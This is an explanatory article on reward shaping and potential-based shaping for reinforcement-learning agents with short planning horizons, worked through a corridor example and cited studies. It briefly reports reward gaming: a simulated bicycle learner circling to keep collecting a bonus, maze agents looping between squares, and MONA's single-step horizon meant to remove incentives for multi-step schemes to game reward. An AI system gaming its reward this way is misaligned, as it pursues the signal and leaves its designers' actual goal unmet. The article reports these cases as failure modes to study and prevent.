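# Learning and shaping rewards for agents with short planning horizons

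## Why an agent with short lookahead misses distant rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent is a program that acts step by step and learns to collect as much reward as possible. Rewards often come late, as in chess, where a program gets its point only at checkmate. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead, or that gives late rewards very little weight, will pass up a large distant reward for a small one close by. Planning further ahead would fix this, but it often takes too much computation. A designer can instead leave the agent unchanged and change the reward it maximises, so that near-term rewards carry information about what comes later.

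### States, rewards and returns

A state, s, describes the agent's situation, such as a robot's position and speed. An action, a, is one of the things the agent can do in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward R(s, a, s′). Together these make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action in every state.

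The agent tries to maximise its expected return, G. This is the sum of the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on from now onwards, with each one shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The closer γ is to zero, the less weight the agent gives to distant rewards. A γ below 1 also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, provided the rewards are bounded (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Control engineers usually minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, but the underlying problem is the same. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) treats both fields as ways of solving one kind of decision process.

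The optimal value function, V*(s), is the best expected return obtainable from state s. An agent that knew V* would need only one step of lookahead to act optimally. It would pick the action with the largest expected R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′), because γV*(s′) already accounts for all later rewards. Without that term or a substitute for it, an agent with short lookahead misses rewards that lie beyond its horizon.

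### A corridor with a small prize at the near end

Suppose an agent stands at the start of a corridor. One step left ends the episode (one run of the task) with a reward of 0.1. Five steps right end it with a reward of 1. No other step gives a reward, the agent cannot turn back once it goes right, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The reward of 1 arrives on the fifth step, so four factors of γ shrink it. Going right is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656, more than six times what the left offers. V* rises along the way, from 0.656 at the start through 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9 to 1 on the last square before the goal. Whether an agent finds the better path depends on how it looks ahead:

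| Agent | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks 1 to 4 steps ahead, γ = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | left |
| Looks 5 or more steps ahead, γ = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.656 | right |
| Looks all the way, γ = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.063 | left |
| Looks all the way, γ = 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.130 | right |

For an agent that looks all the way, the choice flips where γ⁴ = 0.1, which is at a γ of about 0.56.

### Three kinds of short-sighted agent

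**A planner with a fixed lookahead depth** has a model of the environment and searches it H steps deep before it acts. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, write the planner's estimate of an action's value, with d steps left to search, as a recursion:

Q_d(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q_{d−1}(s′, a′)], with Q₀ = 0

The planner misses distant rewards because setting Q₀ to zero treats every state at the edge of the search as worthless. In the corridor, a planner with H = 4 would therefore go left no matter how large the reward at the right end was.

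An agent with short lookahead wanders when there is no small reward nearby. Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird that hunts worms in a small grid of three dead-end corridors. From the worst-placed state, the bird needs a lookahead of 8 to find a worm. With a shorter lookahead, it sometimes values every action at zero and picks one at random.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove how large the loss can get. For episodes of T steps there are deterministic environments in which a planner of depth H falls short of the best return by at least

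R_max × ⌊(T − 1)/(H + 1)⌋

where R_max is the largest single reward and the brackets mean rounding down. With T = 50, the loss is at least nine full rewards at H = 4 and still four at H = 9. The proof uses environments that place the important rewards beyond the planner's reach, so it gives the worst case and no guide to ordinary tasks. It does show that a little extra depth need not buy safety.

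**Model predictive control (MPC)** typically uses a controller that replans over a short window. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (Msaad and McAllister, 2026) describes a controller that solves an optimisation problem over a finite horizon at each time step, applies only the first input, then measures the new state and solves again. The planner above also replans after acting, but MPC usually chooses continuous quantities, such as forces or steering angles, and its optimiser often improves a whole sequence of them by following gradients, whereas a tree search would list the alternatives.

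A planning window of 20 steps, each 0.05 seconds long, covers one second. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), too short a window can make an action with good short-term results attractive even when it leads to a difficult state. The same text distinguishes a receding horizon, which slides forward at constant length, from a shrinking horizon, which always ends at a fixed deadline. A controller with a shrinking horizon plans over the whole remaining task, so it does not have this weakness.

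Replanning sometimes makes up for a short lookahead, because each new window reaches a step further than the last. It cannot do so in the corridor, because the step left ends the episode before the controller makes a second plan. Wang and colleagues found much the same in language-model agents that answered questions by moving from link to link through a graph of facts. They built "myopic traps", actions with a high immediate score that lead into poor regions. Greedy selection, a wider search and a lookahead method all did about equally well when the first move was forced to be correct, and all failed when it was forced to be the trap.

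**A learner with a low discount factor** has no edge to its view. Later rewards just fade. A common summary of how far it looks is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … and comes to 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 2 steps at γ = 0.5. It is a rule of thumb and not a cut-off, so here the size of the reward does matter. If the right end of the corridor paid 100, a learner would go for it at any γ above about 0.18. (The same phrase has another technical meaning. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) it measures roughly how deep an algorithm must search exhaustively before random play is good enough to judge the states it has reached.)

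Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a fork much like the corridor, with an immediate reward of 10 on the left and a delayed reward of 200 on the right. At γ = 0.4 the delayed reward is worth 5.12 and the agent goes left; at γ = 0.5 it is worth 12.50 and the agent goes right. In their other, less intuitive fork, the left again pays 10, while the right pays 0, then 50, then −50. An agent with γ between about 0.28 and 0.72 goes right, because the 50 keeps enough of its value, and the later loss is discounted enough, that the total exceeds 10. Agents with a lower or higher γ go left. A short horizon can make an agent overlook a late cost as well as a late reward, so raising γ a little does not always improve the choice.

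Looking further ahead quickly increases the computation a planner needs. With four actions, there are about a million action sequences of length ten, and every extra step multiplies the number by four. For learners, the limit is often stability. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a widely used learning algorithm failed on a finite task once γ went above 0.99. The longest horizon is also not always the best one for a given learner. When Samiei and colleagues had a simple agent collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid, effective horizons of about 16 steps worked best if the rewards lay close together and about 32 if they lay far apart, although the agent could have used 512 or no discounting. Some designers choose a short horizon deliberately. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues train agents with an effective horizon of a single step, so that training gives them no incentive to set up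 a multi-step scheme for gaming their reward.

### Sparse rewards and discontinuous rewards

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, for instance 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. When the goal is beyond the agent's lookahead, every path the planner examines scores zero, so it has no basis for choosing between them. In the corridor, the agent is slightly worse off, because the only reward signal within its lookahead leads it in the wrong direction.

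A discontinuous reward, which jumps from one value to another, causes trouble for gradient-based optimisers even when it lies well inside the window. For example, the corridor could be a continuous track on which a controller chooses five step lengths of at most 1 each. The reward is 1 if the agent ends at position 5 and 0 if it falls short. The window is long enough to reach the goal, but if the controller's initial step lengths add up to 3, making any one step slightly longer still leaves the agent short, with a reward of 0. All five derivatives are therefore zero, and the optimiser leaves the step lengths unchanged. A planner that tried full steps one by one would have found the goal.

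Contact between objects makes this problem common in robotics. Until a robot's hand touches a box, small changes to the hand's path do not move the box. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) explains that an objective that depends only on the box's motion therefore gives no gradient towards making contact. When objects do collide, the resulting discontinuities can make the computed gradients wrong, according to *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025).

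Adding random noise and averaging the outcomes smooths out a jump, but averaging the derivatives from individual trials can still give the wrong gradient. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a step function. Let θ be the controller's setting and w the noise, and let the outcome be 1 if θ + w is at least zero and 0 otherwise. With θ = −1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the average outcome is 0.16, and it rises at a rate of 0.24 as θ increases. Yet the derivative in each trial is zero, so their average is zero too. Their sample variance is also zero, which makes the wrong estimate look exact. An estimate that uses only the outcomes and the noise, without derivatives, gets the slope right on average, though it usually needs more samples.

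How much this matters in practice is less settled. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) re-examined the earlier experiments and confirmed the effect. But they found that it mattered little on standard simulated robot tasks, where controlling the variance of the gradient estimates was enough for strong results.

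The two faults need different fixes. A longer planning window can include a sparse reward, but it doesn't help with a flat gradient. Smoothing gives the optimiser a slope to follow only if some of the noisy trials reach the jump, and the smoothed objective may have a different optimum from the original.

Poor exploration is a different problem, though it can look the same from outside. An agent that learns by trial and error has to find a reward before it can learn from it, and *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that random actions are unlikely to find a reward at the end of a long and specific path. If a task needs 30 correct choices in a row between two options, random play succeeds about once in a billion attempts. More information solves this problem, but an agent with a short horizon can miss distant rewards even with full information. In the corridor,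 a coin toss at the start reaches the right-hand goal half the time, so a learner with γ = 0.5 collects the reward of 1 repeatedly, estimates its value correctly, and still settles on going left. Wang and colleagues designed their experiments around this distinction. They gave their agents full access to the states, the moves and the evaluation signal, and the greedy ones still walked into the traps.

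### Two rewards in place of one

All this suggests giving the agent a different reward from the one its designer cares about. The designer judges the agent's behaviour by the objective reward, while the agent maximises a surrogate reward. Most work in reinforcement learning uses a single function for both, which Sorg and colleagues call confounding the designer's goals with the agent's.

In the corridor, a surrogate reward of 0.2 for the first step right is enough to change what a planner with H = 1 does. It compares 0.2 with 0.1 and goes right, and the corridor then leads to the goal. The designer records an objective return of 0.656, which excludes the 0.2 because the bonus has no value in itself. A planner with H = 5 does not need the bonus to reach the goal.

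The discount factor γ is likewise a setting of the agent, and the designer can judge the agent's behaviour with a different γ or with no discounting. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis scored simulated foraging agents by the total food they ate, without discounting, while the agents learned with γ = 0.99.

There are several ways to obtain a surrogate. Potential-based shaping scores how promising each state is and adds a bonus for moving to a better one. In the optimal reward problem, a designer tests candidate rewards on the limited agent and keeps the one that earns the most objective reward. Engineers who use MPC can tune the costs inside the short window, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. In MONA, an overseer provides the foresight by rating how useful each action is likely to be later. Leaf evaluation, a closely related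 method, keeps the objective reward but replaces the zero in Q₀ with an estimate of future return at the last state the planner reaches. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) compare leaf evaluation with changing the reward and find that the two are sometimes equivalent.

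## Potential-based shaping and what it does for a limited planner

A designer who can see the whole corridor knows that a bonus of 0.2 for the first step to the right is enough. In a larger task, hand-picked bonuses are risky because the agent may find a way to collect them repeatedly without doing the task. In one early experiment, a learner that received a bonus for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal rode in circles, which let it keep collecting the bonus.

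Potential-based shaping avoids this by charging for a step back roughly what it pays for a step forward. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. On each step, the agent then receives the objective reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

### The policy invariance theorem

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also gives the theorem's second half, which is that no other bonus based on the state, the action and the next state can guarantee this without assumptions about the environment's transitions or rewards. The only exceptions are trivial, such as multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

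The first half has a short proof. Here are the bonuses from the first three steps, discounted in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) survives. The same cancellation, known as telescoping, works for any number of steps T:

Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

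In a task that never ends, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

Because of telescoping, an agent that returns to its starting state also gains almost nothing from shaping, however many bonuses it collected on the way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents on small grid mazes with a bonus that lacks this property because it rewards progress but does not penalize retreat. By their calculation, stepping back and forth between two squares forever yields a discounted reward of about 2, comparable to reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

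The theorem covers an agent that maximises its full discounted return, using the same γ that appears in the bonus. Its guarantee is also a limitation, because shaping cannot change which policy such an agent prefers. For example, the learner with γ = 0.5 values the left end of the corridor at 0.1 and the right end at 0.063. Shaping with γ = 0.5 subtracts Φ(start) from both values, so the learner still goes left, whatever the potential. To redirect this learner, the designer has to use a discount factor in the bonus that differs from the learner's.

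### Shaping as leaf evaluation

A planner with a fixed lookahead depth does not maximise the full return, so the theorem leaves its choices open. If the sum stops after H steps, the last potential does not vanish:

shaped H-step return = original H-step return + γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

Every plan starts from the same state, so Φ(s₀) doesn't affect which plan scores highest. The term γ^H Φ(s_H) raises the scores of plans that end in states where Φ is high. The planner therefore behaves exactly as if it used leaf evaluation on the objective reward, with Φ in place of the zero in Q₀.

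Sorg and colleagues prove that every leaf evaluation has an equivalent potential-based reward, and vice versa. They add that a constant offset could in principle affect some approximate planning algorithms, though not the ones they study. The potentials in the middle of a plan cancel, so shaping cannot distinguish between two plans that earn the same objective reward and finish in the same state, whereas a more general reward can.

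The ideal potential is V*. Suppose a planner is exact, meaning that it has a correct model and weights every possible next state by its true probability. Since V*(s) equals the largest expected R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) over the available actions, an exact planner with V* at its leaves computes the correct V* one layer up, and so on to the root. It therefore chooses optimal actions at any depth H ≥ 1.

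With V* as the potential, an optimal action gets a shaped score of 0, and any other action gets minus the return the agent would lose by taking it.

This correction is only partial for planners that sample possible futures. Sorg and colleagues tested one on simulated marble mazes, 5 × 5 grids with eight pits in which one move in five failed. The planner sampled only two possible next states for each action. With V* at the leaves, it did better at depth 1 than at depth 3. V* accounts for what lies below the last layer, but it doesn't correct sampling errors above it. Each extra layer adds sampling noise, and choosing the largest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high.

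### The corridor with one step of lookahead

Suppose a planner with H = 1 and γ = 0.9 is at the start of the corridor. Going left earns a reward of 0.1 and ends the episode, where the potential is zero, so it scores 0.1 − Φ(start). Going right earns no immediate reward and leads to the next square, so it scores 0.9 × Φ(next) − Φ(start). With Φ = V*, going right scores 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0, and going left scores 0.1 − 0.656 = −0.556.

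A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so a practical potential is a guess or a learned approximation. One rough guess rises in equal steps along the corridor, with values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on the five squares before the goal. Another common choice is minus the distance to the goal. Divided by five here, it gives −1, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2 on the same squares.

| Potential | Φ(start) | Φ(next) | Left | Right | Choice |
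|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | left |
| V* | 0.656 | 0.729 | −0.556 | 0 | right |
| Rising from 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.16 | right |
| Minus distance | −1 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.28 | left |

The rising potential works even though it is far from the true values. At H = 1, the planner only needs 0.9 × Φ(next) to exceed 0.1, so any Φ(next) above 0.111 is enough, although the true value is 0.729.

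The distance potential fails, even though it also climbs towards the goal by 0.2 per square. It equals the rising potential minus 1.2 everywhere except at the two ends of the corridor, where it is zero. Every square between the ends therefore has a negative potential, so leaving by the nearest exit looks like a large improvement. The planner goes left at every depth from 1 to 4. At H = 5 it can reach both ends, which have the same potential of zero, and it goes right.

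A potential can also make the planner choose wrongly where it would otherwise choose correctly. Suppose the right-hand end gave a reward of only 0.05. Going left would then be correct, since the right would be worth 0.033 at the start, and the unshaped planner with H = 1 does go left. With the rising potential, it scores right at 0.16 and left at −0.1 as before, so it goes right, away from the better reward. The theorem still holds, because an agent that maximised the full return would go left with or without shaping, but its guarantee does not extend to this planner.

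Planning deeper reduces the harm done by a poor potential. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, analyse value iteration, an algorithm that extends its planning by one step with every sweep over the states. With shaping, and starting from zero, its error after n sweeps is at most γ^n times the largest gap between V* and Φ. Without shaping, the bound is γ^n times the largest value of V*. At γ = 0.9, ten steps of planning cut the effect of a bad potential to about 35 per cent of its original size. A designer limited to shallow search can compensate with a better potential.

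### Where episodes end and where plans end

The theorem's proof assumed a task that never ends. Most tasks end, and then the term γ^N Φ(s_N) remains in the return, where s_N is the state in which the episode stops. This term depends on what the agent did, so it can change which policy is best.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to a goal with a reward of 0, and another leads to a goal with a reward of 100. A careless designer has given the first goal a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. With shaping and a discount factor of γ, the first goal scores 1,000γ and the second scores 100 + 10γ. The agent prefers the first goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers nearly every discount factor used in practice.

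The shaping rewards total −Φ(s₀) in every episode if the potential is counted as zero in whichever state the episode stops, because the last step then subtracts whatever the potentials had added along the way. That state keeps its ordinary potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode. Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the bonus on the final step, but this does not work because the total then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state.

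The rule protects an agent that adds up rewards over the whole episode, but shaping that follows it can make things worse for an agent that gives more weight to the next few steps, as the distance potential did in the corridor. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove a general version of that failure. If all potentials are negative or zero, a step into any terminal state, even a disastrous one, earns a bonus of −Φ(s). One of their mazes has a line of lava with a single gap, and touching the lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, with a potential based on straight-line distance, a step into the lava earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The bonuses even out over a whole episode, so dying is never optimal. Yet during the first 500,000 training steps, 53 per cent of episodes with this potential ended in lava, against 23 per cent without shaping.

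At the edge of a planner's search, however, the potential must not be zero, because γ^H Φ(s_H) is the only part of the shaping that affects the choice of plan. If a designer applied the zero rule there, shaping would subtract Φ(s₀) from every plan's return and leave the choice unchanged. Grześ remarks that planning requires a non-zero potential at the edge of the search, but the paper's conclusion also extends the zero rule to the search paths of UCT, a planner that samples its way through a tree. Taken literally, that would remove the help a short search needs. The safer reading is that the potential is zero only where the task ends, and keeps its value if the search stops before then.

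Training episodes that stop at a time limit fall between the two cases, because the learner's return ends before the task does. Canonaco and colleagues study the bias that results if the designer leaves the last potential in place. Suppose the corridor allowed the agent to stand still, and episodes stopped after 20 steps. With the rising potential, an agent that waited on the last square before the goal would collect 0.9²⁰ × 1 = 0.12 from shaping. That is more than the 0.1 from the left exit, although waiting earns no objective reward.

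For tasks whose only aim is to reach a goal, they prove that shaping keeps the order of all policies that get there within the time limit. In an eight-room navigation task, plain shaped Q-learning accordingly did better than a scheme that runs a second learner to remove the bias, at twice the computation. For general tasks, they show that the best policy stays best if the time limit H satisfies

H > log_γ [ (V_best − V_second) / (Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ)) ]

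where V_best and V_second are the expected returns of the best and second-best policies, and rewards and potentials lie between zero and their maxima. If "go left" and "go right" are the only two policies in the corridor, the fraction is 0.556/11, and the formula asks for at least 29 steps. A limit of 5 is in fact enough. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, and it becomes demanding when the two best policies are nearly equal.

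### Planning when the state is uncertain

Often an agent cannot determine exactly which state it is in, so its planner uses a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The search has to branch on possible observations as well as actions, so planners that must act in real time usually use a short lookahead.

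*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) extended shaping to partially observable problems by assigning potentials to beliefs. A belief's potential can be the average of the potentials of its possible states, but it can also measure something no single state has, such as how certain the agent is. If the potential is a convex function of the belief, many standard planners for these problems still work.

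Their test was RockSample, a benchmark in which an agent on a grid has to check rocks of unknown quality, sample only the good ones and then leave. The reward is 10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for sampling a bad one and 10 for leaving the grid. Leaving is a trap much like the left end of the corridor, because a planner with short lookahead takes the certain 10 whenever it can and gives up the rocks it has not yet checked.

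Eck and colleagues tried three potentials. The first rewarded certainty about the rocks, the second rewarded being close to a rock whose quality was still uncertain, and the third ranked being sure about every rock above leaving the grid. At the shortest lookahead depths, all three earned more objective reward than planning without shaping, and none did significantly worse at any depth. The third, which was the one aimed at the specific mistake the short planner made, did much better than no shaping. This suggests that a designer should find out where the planner goes wrong before writing the potential.

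The paper also argues that an agent which optimises the shaped reward still optimises the original one. This can't be true of the short planners in the experiment, since they earned more reward because shaping changed their choices. Grześ notes that a later proof by the same group establishes this invariance only as the lookahead grows towards infinity.

### What shaping does for a learner

For learners, shaping acts as a first guess at the return. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state, and updates one entry after each step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. Learner A starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping bonus. Learner B receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s.

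As long as B's entries equal A's plus Φ(s), B's correction after a step with reward r is proportional to

r + γ max_a′ [Q_A(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q_A(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Rearranged, this is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ Q_A(s′, a′) − Q_A(s, a), which is A's correction with the bonus included. Both tables change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at Φ(s). Because that difference is the same for every action in a state, the learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all do. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence carries over to learners that replace the table with a neural network.

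The result suggests that a bad potential does more lasting harm to a fixed-depth planner than to a learner. Experience gradually overwrites a learner's first guess, so with enough exploration a bad potential only slows learning. The planner applies the potential afresh at every decision and nothing overwrites it, so a bad one keeps reducing its reward for as long as it runs.

Wiewiora points out that if the initial Q-values are too low, a learner may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal for the first time. In deterministic environments, initial values that are too high keep this number polynomial, because the learner keeps trying actions until experience lowers their estimated values.

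The choice of potential made a large difference in the lava experiments. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents that could see only a 7 × 7 patch of a 9 × 9 grid, with ten runs for each kind of reward. The success rate, averaged over the whole of training, was 0.56 without shaping, 0.45 with a potential based on straight-line distance and 0.84 with one based on the shortest path around the lava. The difference between the first two was within the noise. Straight-line distance does not account for the lava, while the shortest path runs through the gap that the unshaped agents had trouble finding.

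The better potential, based on shortest paths, was less reliable than no shaping in a maze with a wall in place of the lava and a smaller 5 × 5 view. Three of 10 runs with this potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all the unshaped runs did learn. The cause is unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one likely explanation, that negative potentials reward standing still. An agent that stays in place receives (γ − 1)Φ(s) on every step, which is a small positive bonus when Φ is negative. They raised the potential by 1 to turn this bonus into a penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed.

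### The reward horizon

In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) measure what a good shaping reward achieves using the reward horizon, which is roughly the number of decisions a learner must make before it gets accurate feedback. A task has a reward horizon of H if two conditions hold. First, in every state the optimal policy visits, solving only the next H steps must reveal the best first action, with some small chance of error. Second, the noise in the returns must not be too large compared with the difference between the best policy and its alternatives over those H steps.

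The reward horizon depends on the task and its reward, not on the agent's lookahead depth. An exact planner chooses well if its lookahead is at least as long as the reward horizon. The corridor has a reward horizon of 5. Shaping with V* or the rising potential reduces it to 1, while the distance potential leaves it at 5. The definition applies to any shaping reward, including one that doesn't come from a potential.

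Laud and DeJong also describe a learning algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the reward horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. For each state it learns, the algorithm compares every policy over the next H steps. Laud and DeJong count k^(H−1) × |A|^H of these policies, where |A| is the number of actions and k is the largest number of states that can follow an action. With four actions and two possible outcomes for each, there are 4 policies at H = 1 and 16,384 at H = 5.

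They then tested whether ordinary Q-learning also benefits, using a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They gave the learner the same shaping reward either after every action or as an average after every 5 or 15 actions. The walker took 1,400 episodes to first average 11 metres with feedback after every action, 2,700 with feedback every 5 actions, 4,500 with feedback every 15, and 7,000 with no shaping.

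## Where a learned potential comes from

A learned potential is an easily computed estimate of V*, and its source depends on what information is available to the designer. The estimate usually changes as the agent trains, but the original invariance theorem applies only to fixed potentials.

### Solving a simpler version of the task

A designer can shrink a task by grouping similar states. For example, a robot's position can be recorded to the nearest metre instead of the nearest centimetre. The smaller task is easier to solve, and solving it gives each group a value, which is then used as the potential of every original state in that group.

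Marthi (2007), in *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions*, found that a method of this kind made learning significantly faster. The agent first gathers data for a model of the smaller task over a set number of episodes. The algorithm then solves that model exactly and uses the solution as the potential.

Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, drop the model and learn the group values by trial and error, alongside the task itself. Their algorithm lays two grids over a continuous state space, a fine one for the task and a coarse one for the potential. When the agent moves from coarse cell z to cell z′, or receives a reward r, the algorithm updates the value of z:

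V(z) ← (1 − α)V(z) + α[r + γ^k V(z′)]

k is the number of steps since the last update, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the value. The bracketed expression is the training target. On every step, the learner on the fine grid receives γV(z′) − V(z) in addition to the objective reward.

This learner needs only a rough potential because it still works on the task at full resolution. A planner with a short lookahead needs a finer one, because plans that all end in the same coarse cell get the same potential. The cells must be small enough for some plans to end outside the current cell.

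The invariance guarantee also requires the potential to be zero at the goal. The designer has to set this value explicitly, because a coarse cell can contain both the goal and ordinary states around it, and those states give the cell a positive value. Bahrpeyma notes that for learned potentials in general, training does not reliably produce a zero at terminal states.

Grześ and Kudenko also describe a version for R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with it. In this version, the potential must never be lower than the true best return. To ensure this, they keep a second model in which no move is blocked at first, and they correct it as the agent runs into obstacles. Obstacles can only make routes longer, so the early values are too high, which the requirement allows.

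### Potentials that change during training

The coarse values above change throughout training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that this does not disturb the optimal policy if the bonus uses each state's potential at the time of the visit:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where the agent arrived in s at time t and in s′ at time t′. Each visit has a single number attached to it. The agent gains that number, discounted, when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, even if the state's potential has changed in between. Over two steps, the discounted bonuses are

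[γΦ(s₁, t₁) − Φ(s₀, t₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂, t₂) − Φ(s₁, t₁)]

The terms in Φ(s₁, t₁) cancel, and the sum is γ²Φ(s₂, t₂) − Φ(s₀, t₀). Longer sequences telescope in the same way.

Grześ and Kudenko's published algorithm updates V(z) just before it computes the bonus for leaving z, so the agent gains the old value when it arrives at z and loses the new value when it leaves. This mismatch shrinks as the coarse values settle, and storing the old value would remove it.

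An agent can settle on a policy while its potential is still changing, though some researchers had thought otherwise. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, they gave that state a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. The agents learned the shortest route in both versions, but took longer than agents without shaping.

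A changing potential also breaks Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values, since no starting table can include changes that come later.

### The agent's own value estimate

A designer with no simpler task to solve still has the estimates that the agent builds up as it learns. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use them directly, with the potential

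Φ(s) = η max_a Q(s, a)

where η is a constant that the designer picks. Putting this into the Q-learning target gives

r + γ(1 + η) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − η max_a Q(s, a)

They prove that when values are stored in a table, repeated updates converge if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). In this range, |η| + γ|1 + η| is below 1, and each sweep over the table multiplies the remaining error by at most that factor. The table converges to Q*(s, a) − [η/(1 + η)]V*(s), where Q* and V* are the optimal action values and state values. The subtracted term is the same for every action in a state, so the best action does not change.

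The proven range is narrow, with an upper limit of 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Even at the limit, the potential settles at only (1 − γ)/2 times V*, which is 5 per cent of V* at γ = 0.9. In the corridor, the square to the right of the start would then have a potential of 0.036. A planner with H = 1 would compare 0.9 × 0.036 = 0.033 with the 0.1 on the left, and would still go left. Once learned, the agent's full value estimate would be a better leaf evaluation.

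This kind of shaping gives the agent no new information, so it is not obvious why it should speed up learning. Adamczyk and colleagues offer a partial explanation. For TD(0), the simplest way of learning state values, their bonus has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. Raising the learning rate alone may therefore provide some of the benefit. The equivalence is not exact for the neural networks in their main experiments, where the bonus also affects how the network fits its Q-values.

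Those experiments covered 40 Atari video games. With the best of six positive values of η for each game, scores rose by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and fell in 6. Choosing the best setting after seeing the scores makes the method look better than it is, especially with only five runs per setting. The median score across the games also rose, from 45 to 60 per cent of human level. The best overall η was about 2, roughly 400 times the proven limit at γ = 0.99, so the convergence proof does not cover the setting that worked best.

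### A vision-language model as judge

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use one to judge progress in simulated robot tasks such as opening a window or a microwave door. The designer supplies only a short description of the goal.

The agent first explores without guidance and collects images. The algorithm then draws random pairs of images and asks the model which one is closer to the goal, with "no preference" as a third option. A neural network learns to give each image a score, u, that fits these answers. Its predicted probability that the model prefers image A to image B is

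P(A over B) = e^{u(A)} / (e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)})

Training adjusts the scores to make the model's actual answers as probable as possible. The potential squeezes the score into a fixed range:

Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^{−u(s)}), with Φ = 0 at terminal states

As the agent reaches new parts of the task, the algorithm collects more answers, retrains the network and recomputes the bonus for every stored step.

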